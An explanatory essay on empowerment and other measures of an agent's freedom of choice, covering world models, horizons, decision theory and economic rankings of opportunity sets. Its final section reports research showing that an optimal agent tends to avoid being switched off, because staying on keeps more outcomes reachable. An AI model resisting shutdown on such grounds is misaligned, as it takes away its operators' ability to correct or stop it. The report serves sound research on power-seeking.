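# How an agent's world model shapes its choice when it values future freedom of choice

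## The objective and the world model

An agent that values future freedom of choice, whether a person, an animal or a program, prefers actions that leave it able to do many different things later. It has to infer those later possibilities from its beliefs about how the world behaves, so two agents with the same aim may choose differently. For example, two neighbours, Anna and Ben, are going into town on a Saturday evening without a plan, and both want to be free to decide later where to go. Anna drives because she expects to find a parking space and could then go on by car to the lake, to a friend's village or to the late film across the river. Ben has heard that there is a football match and expects any driver to sit in traffic until ten, so he takes his bicycle, which can reach fewer places but will not get stuck. They both value keeping their options open, but they choose differently because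 they expect different traffic.

### The decision rule

A *state* is a way the world can be, in as much detail as the agent distinguishes, such as Anna's car standing by the market hall at eight o'clock. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. The agent's *world model*, M, covers the states the agent believes possible and gives the probability M(s'|s,a) that the next state will be s' if the agent takes action a in state s. An *option* is an outcome the agent could bring about, possibly after many actions. The late film is an option for Anna at eight, although she would have to drive, park again and buy a ticket first. The *horizon* is the number of future steps over which the agent counts options. Over the next ten minutes Anna and Ben have about equally few options, but over four hours a car makes a large difference.

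A *freedom measure*, F, assigns each state a number for how much freedom of choice it leaves. The usual unit is the *bit*. If an agent can choose among k outcomes and is certain to get the one it picks, it has log₂ k bits of freedom. Two outcomes give 1 bit, four give 2, and each further doubling adds another bit.

The agent then follows a short rule: take the action after which the expected amount of freedom is greatest. In symbols,

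$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} M(s'|s,a)\,F_M(s')$$

For each action, the agent lists the states that might follow, multiplies the freedom in each by its probability, and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total.

The formula uses the model M both to predict the next state and to count what the agent could do from there, which is why F has M as a subscript. Suppose that on the Saturday evening a driver who has parked can reach eight places (3 bits), a driver stuck in traffic only one (0 bits), and a cyclist four (2 bits). Anna puts the chance of parking at 90 per cent, so she expects 2.7 bits from driving and 2 from cycling. Ben puts it at 50 per cent, so he expects only 1.5 bits from driving. Here they disagree about the prediction. But Ben could accept Anna's 90 per cent and still cycle if he believed that the police would close most roads out of town after the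 match. A driver who had parked could then reach perhaps two places (1 bit), so Ben would expect 0.9 bits from driving. He would agree with Anna about the next state but disagree about what anyone could do from it.

An agent that maximises an ordinary reward, with a known reward for each state, does not need its model to score states. Suppose Anna wanted only to see the late film, and valued a seat in the cinema at 1 and everything else at 0. She would still need her model to predict where each step would take her, possibly over a long route through the streets, but these values would stay the same whatever she came to believe about the roads. An agent that seeks freedom uses its model to score states as well, so a change in its beliefs about the roads also changes the score of a car by the market hall. It can therefore predict the next state perfectly and still choose badly because it scores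 that state wrongly.

### Freedom as an end and as a means

The rule does not depend on why the agent wants freedom, and people have wanted it for different reasons, which the economist Amartya Sen (1987) sets out in *Freedom of Choice*. He describes how standard consumer theory values a shopper's budget set, which contains every bundle of goods she can afford, by the one bundle she picks. If every other bundle were removed, she would have no choice left but would be just as well off by this measure. That makes sense if freedom is only a means and she already knows what she wants. But if having a choice is valuable in itself, she has lost something of value.

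Sen finds this division within political camps rather than between them. Milton Friedman defends free choice chiefly because it is productive, whereas James Buchanan thinks democratic procedures have no general defence of that kind and argues for liberties on other grounds. Among socialists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner justify individual freedoms by their effect on the allocation of resources, while Karl Marx treats the free development of individuals as part of the goal. Sen also warns that the amount of freedom a person has is distinct from its contribution to her well-being, which matters for any measure of freedom. Removing options she would never have taken reduces her freedom even if it does her no harm.

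An agent can value freedom as a means even when it does not yet know its goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people immediately say yes, even with no bottle to open and without comparing possible lives with and without a corkscrew. Salge et al. take this as a sign that people value being prepared, and they suggest that living things use preparedness as a proxy for evolutionary fitness, which no animal can calculate. In economics, Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed that a person who prefers larger sets of opportunities can be described as someone unsure of her own future tastes. Nehring, in *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, writes that a person may refuse to value a set by its best member because she is uncertain what she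 will prefer, or because she cares about freedom of choice as such.

An agent's reason for valuing freedom affects what its world model must contain. If it wants freedom only as a means, it must also predict its own future wants, and an option it is certain it will never want adds nothing. Once it knows its goal for sure, it has no reason to give up anything to keep its alternatives, whereas an agent that values freedom for its own sake will still make sacrifices to keep them.

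An intermediate position suits most of the freedom measures in use. The philosopher Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, adopts Ian Carter's distinction between the specific value of a liberty, which is the value of being free to do some particular thing, and its non-specific value, which it has simply as liberty. One reason to think liberty has non-specific value is that people make mistakes about value. A traveller may be sure that the blue car is the best way to go and be wrong. A second option protects her against that error, and a train does so better than a red car. This reason is practical, since the second option might turn out to be better, but it still supports keeping options without first deciding what each is worth, which is how a measure in bits treats them.

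### Origins of the objective

The best-known short statement of the aim is the "ethical imperative" that ends Heinz von Foerster's lecture *On Constructing a Reality* (1973): "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." Von Foerster, a physicist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), spent nearly all of the lecture on perception. He had the audience close the left eye, fix the right one on a mark and move the page until a black spot beside the mark fell on the blind part of the retina. The spot vanishes, and the viewer sees no hole where it was. From this and other cases he argued that a nervous system computes the reality its owner lives in. On this account, the choices that people should increase are choices in a world they have partly constructed. An option missing from an agent's world model is like the vanished spot, because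 nothing in the model shows that it is missing.

The imperative doesn't specify whose choices to count or how to count them. Von Foerster returned to it eighteen years later in a lecture to family therapists, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991). He distinguished moral codes, in which people tell others "thou shalt", from ethics, in which a person can only say "I shall". That distinction establishes who is under the obligation but doesn't provide a method for counting choices.

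Economists worked separately on how to count options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three plausible axioms for ranking sets of opportunities by the freedom they offer, and proved that anyone who accepts all three must rank the sets solely by the number of options in them, a principle they call naive. Rankings of this kind take the sets as given, whereas an agent must infer from its world model which opportunities an action will leave it.

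The work that joined the two problems began at the University of Hertfordshire in 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, looked for one quantity that could guide any organism or robot without a goal designed for the case. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account each let their owner do more things. They also drew on the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. But counting moves doesn't work as a general measure, because different actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to different results on different occasions. The three researchers therefore turned to information theory for a measure that counts only the differences an agent can reliably make.

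### Entropy, information and empowerment

A light switch can illustrate the three quantities. Let A be the position of the switch and O be what a person in the room then observes of the lamp.

*Entropy* is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it:

$$H(O) = -\sum_o p(o)\log_2 p(o)$$

If the lamp is on half the time, the entropy is 1 bit. If it is on 90% of the time, guessing "on" is usually correct, and the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. If it is never on, the entropy is zero.

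*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O|A)$$

Here H(O|A) is the uncertainty about the lamp that remains once the switch position is known. If a person sets the switch by tossing a coin and the wiring is sound, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp before one looks at the switch and none afterwards, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, the lamp stays dark, so there is no uncertainty to reduce and the mutual information is zero. An environment can also vary a lot and still give an agent no control. If a faulty lamp goes on and off at random, its entropy is 1 bit, but knowing the switch position does not reduce it, so the mutual information is again zero.

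Mutual information still depends on habit as well as on wiring. Someone who leaves the switch up nine times in ten passes only 0.47 bits through a perfectly good circuit. *Channel capacity* removes the habit by taking the largest mutual information that any pattern of use could produce:

$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O)$$

This is 1 bit for the working switch, no matter who lives in the house. It is zero for the cut wire and the random lamp, because no way of using the switch gives any control over the lamp.

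*Empowerment* is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what it later observes. For an agent in state s with a horizon of n steps,

$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; O_n \mid s)$$

where Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and O_n is the observation after the last of them. In a world without chance this comes down to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach, which agrees with the count of bits above: a dimmer with four settings gives 2 bits. The outcomes must be distinguishable to the agent itself. Klyubin and his co-authors point out that a neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, the patient cannot know of that control, and it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. The maximum in the formula also describes only what the agent could do.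 An agent that values a working light switch has no need to keep flicking it.

If empowerment, calculated with M, replaces F_M, the decision rule describes an agent that maximises empowerment. An experiment from the same year illustrates how much empowerment depends on the dynamics. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, describes a simulated agent on an endless grid that can step in four directions or stay put, and that senses its own position. In five steps it can reach 61 cells from anywhere, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, at every point. The researchers then added a box and let the agent sense the box's position too. When the box could not be moved, it blocked some paths, and empowerment fell as low as 5.86 bits (58 cells) near it. When the agent could push the box, empowerment near it rose as high as 7.79 bits, because each final position of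 the agent could now be combined with several positions of the box. An agent seeking empowerment should therefore keep away from the fixed box and stay close to the movable one. The two cases differed only in what happened when the agent walked into the box; the measure, the sensor and the available actions were the same.

In that experiment the researchers calculated empowerment from the true rules of the grid. An agent that has to predict for itself whether a box will move can rely only on its world model. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a way of identifying preferred states once the local dynamics are known, and contrast it with curiosity-based methods, which drive an agent to explore. They also distinguish an agent's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and the world around it, from the value it uses to make decisions. That value comes from the agent's world model,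 and a poor model can skew it, so they write that it is more accurately called the agent's approximation of its own empowerment.

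## From predicted consequences to a chosen action

An agent that follows the decision rule goes through the same few operations before every action. Suppose it stands at a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to a room with four exits, and the right branch leads to a hall with eight. Each door locks behind the agent, so it cannot turn back. Its world model represents all of this correctly.

The agent can go left or right, and it predicts that left leads to the room and right to the hall. For each of these states, it lists the sequences of actions it could carry out from there, up to its horizon, and predicts where each sequence would end. With a horizon of one step, it finds four sequences from the room and eight from the hall, all ending in different places. It uses these end states to score the future freedom each state offers, which is 2 bits for the room and 3 bits for the hall.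 Each first action leads to one certain state, so the agent doesn't need to average scores across possible outcomes. It goes right because the hall has the higher score.

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) ran this procedure in a small simulated world of blocks inspired by the game Minecraft. On each turn their agent had twelve possible actions: step in one of four directions, pick up or put down a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It scored the state after each action by the number of places it could reach in 15 further steps, then chose the action with the highest score, settling ties at random. A full count would have required trying 12¹⁵ sequences for every state, or about 15 quadrillion, so the agent tried 1,000 random sequences and counted the different places where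 they ended. This method can undercount the reachable places but never overcount them. A place where one random sequence in a thousand ends has a 63 per cent chance of being counted, and a place where one in ten thousand ends has a chance of under 10 per cent. As a result, the agent tended to favour states whose surroundings it could reach in several ways.

In one experiment, a stream of lava separated the agent from the larger part of its world. An agent next to lava died, and its move commands then had no effect. Every sequence then ended in the same place, which gives 0 bits, so the agent avoided lava without any separate penalty for dying. It usually picked up a block, carried it to the stream, put it over the lava and crossed. It had not been given the goal of building a bridge and compared only states one step ahead, but holding a block already raised its score, presumably because some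 of the 15-step sequences from there included placing the block and walking across. The same one-step comparison can leave an agent stuck if every neighbouring state scores lower than its present one and a much better state lies a few steps further on.

### Counting without chance

The score in bits follows from the definition of empowerment as the largest value of H(O_n) − H(O_n|Aⁿ) that any way of choosing the action sequence could produce. In a world without chance, the sequence settles the outcome. Anyone who knows the sequence has no uncertainty left about the end, so the second term is zero and only the entropy of the outcome matters. Entropy over k outcomes is greatest when all k are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ k. An agent can always make them equally likely by picking one sequence for each reachable outcome and choosing among those sequences at random. Therefore

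$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} H(O_n \mid s) = \log_2 |R_n(s)|$$

where R_n(s) is the set of distinguishable outcomes that the agent can reach from s in n steps. If several sequences end in the same place, they count once.

In the paper with the box experiment, Klyubin and colleagues also placed an agent in a maze of 10 by 10 cells. It had the same five actions and position sensor as on the open grid, and it stayed in place if it tried to step into a wall. The agent had 5ⁿ sequences of n actions to consider, but many of them retrace their own path or reach the same cell as another sequence. Even on an open grid, they lead to only 2n² + 2n + 1 different cells, and the maze's walls reduce that number further.

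| Horizon n | Action sequences (5ⁿ) | Cells within reach, worst to best position | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 to 5 | 1 to 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 3 to 13 | 1.58 to 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 11 to 46 | 3.46 to 5.52 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | about 23 to 85 | 4.50 to 6.41 |

With a one-step horizon, a cell's empowerment depends only on the walls around it. With a ten-step horizon, empowerment tended to be higher in more central cells, meaning those with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. An agent can therefore learn something about the whole maze from a model of its surroundings. Salge and colleagues warn in their 2013 survey that this cannot hold in general, because the world may be different just beyond the horizon.

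A longer horizon does not always help. With 100 steps the agent could get from any cell of the maze to any other, so every cell would score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. The same happens to an agent that can sense every action it has ever taken, because all 5ⁿ action sequences then end in distinguishable states, wherever it starts. The survey's name for this is the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that nothing in the world stands out to them.

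### A longer horizon at the fork

Counting one step further can reverse the agent's choice at the fork. Suppose each exit of the room leads to four further places, all different, while each exit of the hall leads into a closet. An agent that counts two steps beyond the room or hall finds 4 × 4 = 16 places through the room, worth 4 bits, but still only 8 through the hall, worth 3 bits, so it goes left. The agent's beliefs about the building need not have changed, since its world model may have included the closets all along, but a one-step count stops too early for them to affect the choice.

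The designer has to choose the horizon n, because the definition of empowerment doesn't specify it. Each additional step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of actions. This choice can matter as much as the agent's knowledge of the building.

### When outcomes depend on chance

Chance can affect which state follows the first action, so the agent averages over the possible states. Chance can also make the same sequence of later actions end in different places. Counting the reachable places would then overstate the agent's freedom, because it may end up in a place without having been able to choose it. The agent instead needs to calculate the capacity of a noisy channel, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from 1972.

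The algorithm starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence a it then measures how much the outcomes of that sequence differ from the average outcomes of all sequences at their current probabilities:

$$d(a) = \sum_o p(o|a)\log_2\frac{p(o|a)}{p(o)}$$

The algorithm multiplies the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), rescales the results to add up to 1, and repeats. This shifts probability toward sequences with distinctive outcomes. After each round, the average of d(a) is an estimate of the empowerment, and the algorithm stops when this estimate hardly changes.

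An example with three buttons shows how this works. One button opens the left door, one opens the right door, and the third opens either door at random. At the start, each button has probability 1/3 and each door opens half the time. For the two reliable buttons d is 1 bit, and for the random button it is 0, so the first estimate is 2/3 of a bit. The next probabilities are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, which give an estimate of 0.8 bits. The next two estimates are 0.89 and 0.94 bits, and later ones approach 1 bit, which is correct because the agent can choose between two doors and the random button adds nothing.

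So far a sequence has been a fixed list that the agent draws up in advance, which engineers call open-loop control. In a world with chance, a plan that reacts to events can achieve more. For example, suppose a revolving door releases people at random into one of two corridors. One corridor has the garden on the left and the street on the right, and the other has them reversed. An agent that decides beforehand which way to turn ends up in the garden half the time whichever way it chooses, so fixed lists give it 0 bits of control over where it ends up. If it can see which corridor it is in before turning, it has 1 bit. The 2013 survey suggested that such feedback would probably make little difference in most settings and would take much more computation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig,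 2026) includes feedback from the start, letting each action depend on everything the person has observed so far, because people watch what happens as they act.

Averaging over next states raises a separate issue, which the fork also illustrates. Let the hall have eight exits with probability q and only two otherwise, and let the agent see which it is on arrival. The room still has four exits, and the horizon is one step again. In bits, the agent expects

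$$3q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 2q$$

from the hall and 2 from the room, so it goes right when q is above 1/2. If it counts exits instead, it expects

$$8q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 6q$$

from the hall and 4 from the room, so it goes right when q is above 1/3. At q = 0.4 the hall is worth 1.8 bits, less than the room, but it has 4.4 expected exits, more than the room.

Two agents that agree on every fact about the building can therefore take different branches. In bits, going from four exits to two loses as much as going from four to eight gains. An agent that counts exits gives the gain of four twice the weight of the loss of two, so an agent that counts bits is more cautious about the hall. A better world model would not settle which of them is right, because they disagree about how to measure freedom (bits and plain counts are only two of the measures in use). But a wrong value of q can lead either agent to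 choose the wrong branch by its own standard.

### What the agent could do and what it will do

In each of these calculations, the agent works out where each exit would lead if it took it, without predicting which one it will take. In the survey, Salge and colleagues explicitly assume that whatever selects the actions is free to act, regardless of the agent's actual strategy. As with the light switch, the probabilities that achieve the maximum are used only to score a state, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against mistaking them for a model of what a person will do.

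In the block world, one version of the agent could not climb and began on top of five layers of earth. It usually stayed on the surface, because it could not have climbed back out after digging down. It still counted the places below as reachable, since it could have dug down to them, so its score included options it usually refused. Leaving those places out would make the scoring circular, because the score would depend on the agent's choice, which already depends on the score.

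To count in this way, an agent needs a world model that covers actions it will never take. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish a model of the environment, which predicts observations for any actions, from a joint model, which predicts what the agent and environment will do together. A joint model can be far smaller. In their example, the environment holds a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a coin toss, the other keeps it, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading. An agent that can keep the bit indefinitely can go on collecting readings, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states to track how confident the agent could become. But if the agent's program always resets the bit after keeping it once or twice, only finitely many of these states ever occur, and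 a finite joint model predicts the whole interaction. That model doesn't cover what would happen if the agent kept the bit a third time in a row. An agent that learns only from its own past behaviour may acquire such a model, and would then find no options outside that behaviour.

Rehn (2021) argues in *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that learning imposes a similar requirement. An agent that receives a reward after a long series of actions has to work out which of them mattered, so it must be able to imagine having acted otherwise. But Rehn measures freedom by what the agent is inclined to do, as the entropy of its choice probabilities. Someone invited by a friend to raise an arm has 1 bit of this freedom if they are equally likely to do it or not. If an attacker will push them off a cliff unless they raise it, and they are 99 per cent likely to comply,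 they have only about 0.1 bits. This fits well with how people ordinarily talk about coercion, but the measure also falls when one option is simply much better than the rest. An agent that maximised it would therefore have a reason to avoid any place with an outstanding option. Counting reachable outcomes avoids this problem, because preferring one outcome does not reduce the number the agent can reach.

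### When the agent can predict itself

Suppose the agent at the fork can read its own program and works out that it will go right and leave the hall by the third door. If it counted only the outcomes it predicts as options, it would find one option in the hall and, by similar reasoning, one in the room. Both branches would score 0 bits, so the rule would give it no reason to prefer either. Partial self-knowledge has a similar but weaker effect. An agent that expects to use one door nine times in ten and another door otherwise would find only 0.47 bits. The agent would therefore find less freedom as it got better at predicting its own choices, even though the building stayed the same.

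An agent that asks what would happen *given that* it takes some other door may get no answer. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows why with a problem in which an agent must take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, then taking the ten has probability zero. The probability of any result given that it takes the ten is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the agent has no value to compare with the five.

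An agent that reasons by logical proof can reach a bad answer, which is worse than reaching none. In the example of the two bills, the agent searches for proofs about how much it would get from each. It takes the five if it finds a proof that favours the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Consider the statement "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If this statement had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of the statement would then be true. So would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a reasoner that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the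 five, and further thought will not correct the mistake. An agent that seeks freedom could reject the hall in the same way, by proving "if I go to the hall, I find no exits", which would be true because the agent does not go there.

Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that is slightly unsure of its own act. The conditional probabilities then exist, but they may describe the wrong circumstances. An agent that nearly always goes left may believe that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it would judge the hall by what a broken agent could do there. A better remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at random moments it cannot foresee, so that it gains real experience of the hall. But this experience can also mislead if other people respond to the agent's settled habits. A security guard might get away with one unpredictable theft, but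 an employer who judges character well would never hire a guard who steals as a rule.

### Options as interventions

Empowerment avoids the division by zero because its probabilities come from interventions, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense. Intervening on a variable means replacing whatever normally produces it with a fixed value and leaving every other mechanism unchanged (*Directed Information*, 2026). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes how this applies to a decision. One draws a graph of causes and effects that includes the agent's act, cuts the links between the act and its causes, sets the act to each possible value in turn and follows the effects. The agent's certainty that it will leave by the third door concerns the causes of its act, which the cut removes, so it can predict its own choice perfectly and still count eight exits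 from the hall.

Interventions also keep an agent from mistaking correlation for control. Suppose a man carries an umbrella exactly when the forecast is for rain, and the forecast is always right. Anyone who calculated his empowerment from a record of his days could credit him with control over the rain, because the umbrella predicts it perfectly. If he decided by coin toss whether to take the umbrella, the correlation would disappear. Salge and colleagues therefore allow empowerment to be calculated from recorded data only if one can rule out a common cause of action and observation.

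Soares and Fallenstein describe two of the method's limits. The graph must contain the agent's act as a single item, but an exact description of a machine lists transistors and has no item for the act. If someone adds that item by hand, the graph may leave out side effects of the decision itself, such as one action taking more computation than another and overheating the machine. These limits hardly matter in the maze or the block world, where the designers supplied a fixed list of actions. They matter more for an agent that runs on several machines at once, because it is unclear where the agent ends and its environment begins.

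Copies of the agent cause a deeper difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic programs that play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An intervention changes one player's move without changing the other's. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so each program defects and gets 1. Many decision theorists accept defecting as rational. But the programs always make the same move, so the outcomes in which their moves differ cannot occur, and both would get 2 if they cooperated.

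A count of options can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose two identical robots face two doors, and a door jams if both try it at once. Each robot varies its own move while holding the other's fixed, and finds a door it could get through. But because they are identical, they always pick the same door, and neither gets through. The interventional definition gives the right options for a lone agent with a fixed list of actions, even one that can predict itself, but it can include impossible outcomes when something else in the world reasons the same way as the agent.

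An agent could instead treat its own act as evidence of what similar agents will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions together with their observations. Such an agent expects its copy to act as it does, so it cooperates. By the same reasoning, the robots would foresee the jam. But such an agent again has to form beliefs about acts it does not expect to perform, and it may form them badly. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a variant of AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that weighs every computable environment. The variant models its actions and observations as one joint sequence. The paper proves that for some sequences of actions, the variant's predictions never converge to the truth, even in an environment where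 each observation repeats the last action. An agent with two actions has a full bit of control at every step in that environment, but this one could fail to recognise it.

The proof relies on action sequences that an adversary picks, and whether the agent would ever produce them itself is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment. They prefer a variant with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that may consult the oracle. With it, the agent can model its own behaviour, although the theory still assumes unlimited computing power.

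## What counts as a separate option

Every count in the maze depended on the size of a cell. If the designers had halved the width of every cell without changing the walls or the agent's reach, each cell would have become four and every position would have gained 2 bits. The agent would still have preferred the same positions. But if they had halved the width of the cells in only one corner, the agent would have had a reason to move toward that corner, even though it could do nothing new there.

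An agent therefore uses the states in its world model as the units for counting its options. Economists also had difficulty deciding what counts as a separate option when they tried to rank sets of options without a model of an agent.

### Two buses and a train

Pattanaik and Xu derived their rule of simple counting from three axioms. *Indifference between no-choice situations* means all sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since none offers a choice. *Strict monotonicity* means two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. *Independence* means adding the same new option to two sets never changes which offers more freedom.

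A town has a train, a blue bus and a red bus. A traveller who can take only the train and a traveller who can take only the red bus are equally free, because neither has a choice. If both can also take the blue bus, independence implies that they are still equally free, so a train and a bus offer as much freedom as two buses that differ only in their paint. Steps like this one make any two sets of the same size equal, and strict monotonicity ranks larger sets above smaller ones, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

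Most people would say that the traveller with the train has more freedom. If they are right, independence is the axiom to give up, because the freedom that the blue bus adds depends on what else is available. It adds a lot if the other option is a train and almost none if the other option is a red bus.

One reply is to measure how different the options are. In the economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's theory of diversity, the value of a set is the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has, with each attribute counted once. If "is a bus" has a weight of 0.9, each colour 0.1 and "is a train" 1, then the blue bus alone is worth 1, both buses together 1.1, and the blue bus with the train 2. This matches what people expect, but only because someone chose the weights to produce that result, and a person who cared more about the colour of buses would choose different weights.

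Amartya Sen replied that a measure of freedom should take account of the person's own preferences. A choice among three jobs she would hate is hardly as much freedom as a choice among three she would like. But if only her present preferences matter, this can easily lead back to valuing a set by its best member. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, discuss avoiding this by using many preferences at once, such as all those a reasonable person might have. An option is *essential* to a set if removing it would reduce the freedom the set offers. On this approach, an option is essential when at least one of these preferences ranks it best in the set. If nobody could reasonably prefer the red bus to the blue one, the red bus is not essential. But if even one reasonable preference ranks the red bus best, it counts as much as the train. Puppe and Xu acknowledge that their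 ranking does not account for how similar options are, mainly because of an axiom that inessential options never affect a comparison.

Puppe and Xu's ranking can also form a cycle, which is a problem for an agent. To compare two sets, it counts how many members of each are essential in the two sets combined. Suppose there are three slow buses, each the best of the three for somebody, and an express train that everyone prefers to all of them. There are also a boat and a cycle path, each of which some people prefer to every other option. The three buses beat the boat and the cycle path by three to two, and the boat and the cycle path beat the train by two to one. But the train beats the three buses by one to zero, because nobody would take a bus if the train were running. Puppe and Xu give an abstract example with this structure and show that their ranking avoids such inconsistencies only under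 very restrictive conditions. A freedom measure assigns each state a single number, and ranking by numbers can't produce a cycle, so no freedom measure can reproduce this ranking.

All these replies use information that a bare list of options lacks. An agent's world model may already contain some of it. If the model's states record only whether a traveller is on a bus or a train, the two buses count as one option. A large fleet counts as hundreds of options if the states record number plates.

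### Four doors and four measures

Even when the states are fixed, there are several ways to turn them into a score. For example, an agent stands in a lobby with four doors, and its world model correctly describes what is behind each. The agent looks seven steps ahead and stays wherever it ends up.

The first door leads to two exits, and the agent can take either. The second leads to eight lifts, one for each of eight floors. Each lift goes to its own floor half the time, and otherwise to one of the eight floors at random. The third door opens onto a trapdoor that drops the agent into one of sixteen cellars at random. The fourth leads to a water slide with six bends. At each bend, the current carries the agent into the left or right channel at random, and the channels meet again before the next bend. The slide always ends in the same pool.

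Two of the measures are already familiar: the number of places where the agent could end up, and its empowerment. A third comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by drawing goals at random and averaging how well the agent could do on each:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

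Here the goal R gives every state a reward, and V*_R(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a single lasting state gives a POWER of 1/2, a sure choice between two gives 2/3, and a sure choice among k gives k/(k+1). This last value is the average of the largest of k such numbers.

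The fourth measure, *path entropy*, is the uncertainty about the whole route the agent will take. The table gives path entropy for an agent that picks at random whenever it has a choice.

| Behind the door | Possible final places | Empowerment | POWER | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two exits | 2 | **1 bit** | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Eight unreliable lifts | 8 | 0.78 bits | **0.69** | 5.2 bits |
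| Trapdoor | **16** | 0 bits | 0.50 | 4 bits |
| Water slide | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 | **6 bits** |

Agents using the four measures would each choose a different door, although they agree on every probability in the building. The trapdoor and the slide give the agent nothing to decide, so empowerment is zero there, and POWER has the value it would have for an agent with one place to go. An agent that takes a lift reaches the intended floor with probability 9/16 and each other floor with probability 1/16. The floor it reaches has 3 bits of uncertainty, of which about 2.2 remain once the lift is known, so its empowerment is 0.78 bits. Path entropy counts both the lift and the floor, so it is 3 bits for the lift plus those 2.2 bits for the floor. For POWER, the agent takes the lift to whichever floor the goal rewards most. Half the time it gets the best of eight floors, worth 8/9 on average, and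 otherwise it gets a random floor worth 1/2, for an average of 0.69. So a fair chance at the best of eight floors can be worth more than a sure choice between two, even though it gives less control in bits.

POWER also rises more slowly than bits. In the earlier choice between a room with four exits and a hall with either eight or two, an agent that counted exits chose the hall if the probability of eight was above 1/3, and one that used bits chose it if the probability was above 1/2. With POWER, the probability has to be above 3/5, because going from four exits to eight raises the score only from 0.80 to 0.89, while going down to two lowers it to 0.67.

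### Freedom as an average over goals

POWER can represent the similarity of the two buses through the goals. If the buses are equally valuable under every goal, having both gives a POWER of 1/2, the same as having one, while having a bus and a train gives 2/3. If the colour matters for one goal in ten, the second bus raises POWER from 0.50 to about 0.52. A probability distribution over goals takes the place of both the weights in the theory of diversity and the set of reasonable preferences, but someone still has to supply it.

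That distribution can change which state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues point out that a dead end has the highest POWER of all if the only goal is to be in it. They therefore consider every distribution that can be made by shuffling the rewards among the states. If one state's options include a copy of all the options another state offers, at least as many of these distributions give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less.

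The same method gives the paper's main result, which concerns an agent that already has a goal and pursues it perfectly, caring only about average reward in the long run. Turner and colleagues prove that if a fork leads to two separate regions, and one contains a copy of every lasting outcome in the other plus some more, the larger region is the better choice for most goals. For an AI system that its operators can switch off for good, being off is a single lasting outcome, while staying on leaves many others within reach, so staying on is better for most goals. The agent values freedom of choice only as a means to its goal. The proofs assume a finite world that the agent observes completely, and the researchers caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. Higher POWER also doesn't always make a state more useful. In one of their examples, a state with three lasting outcomes within reach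 has a POWER of 3/4, against 2/3 for its neighbour, but going there is best for only a third of goals because it is a detour for the rest.

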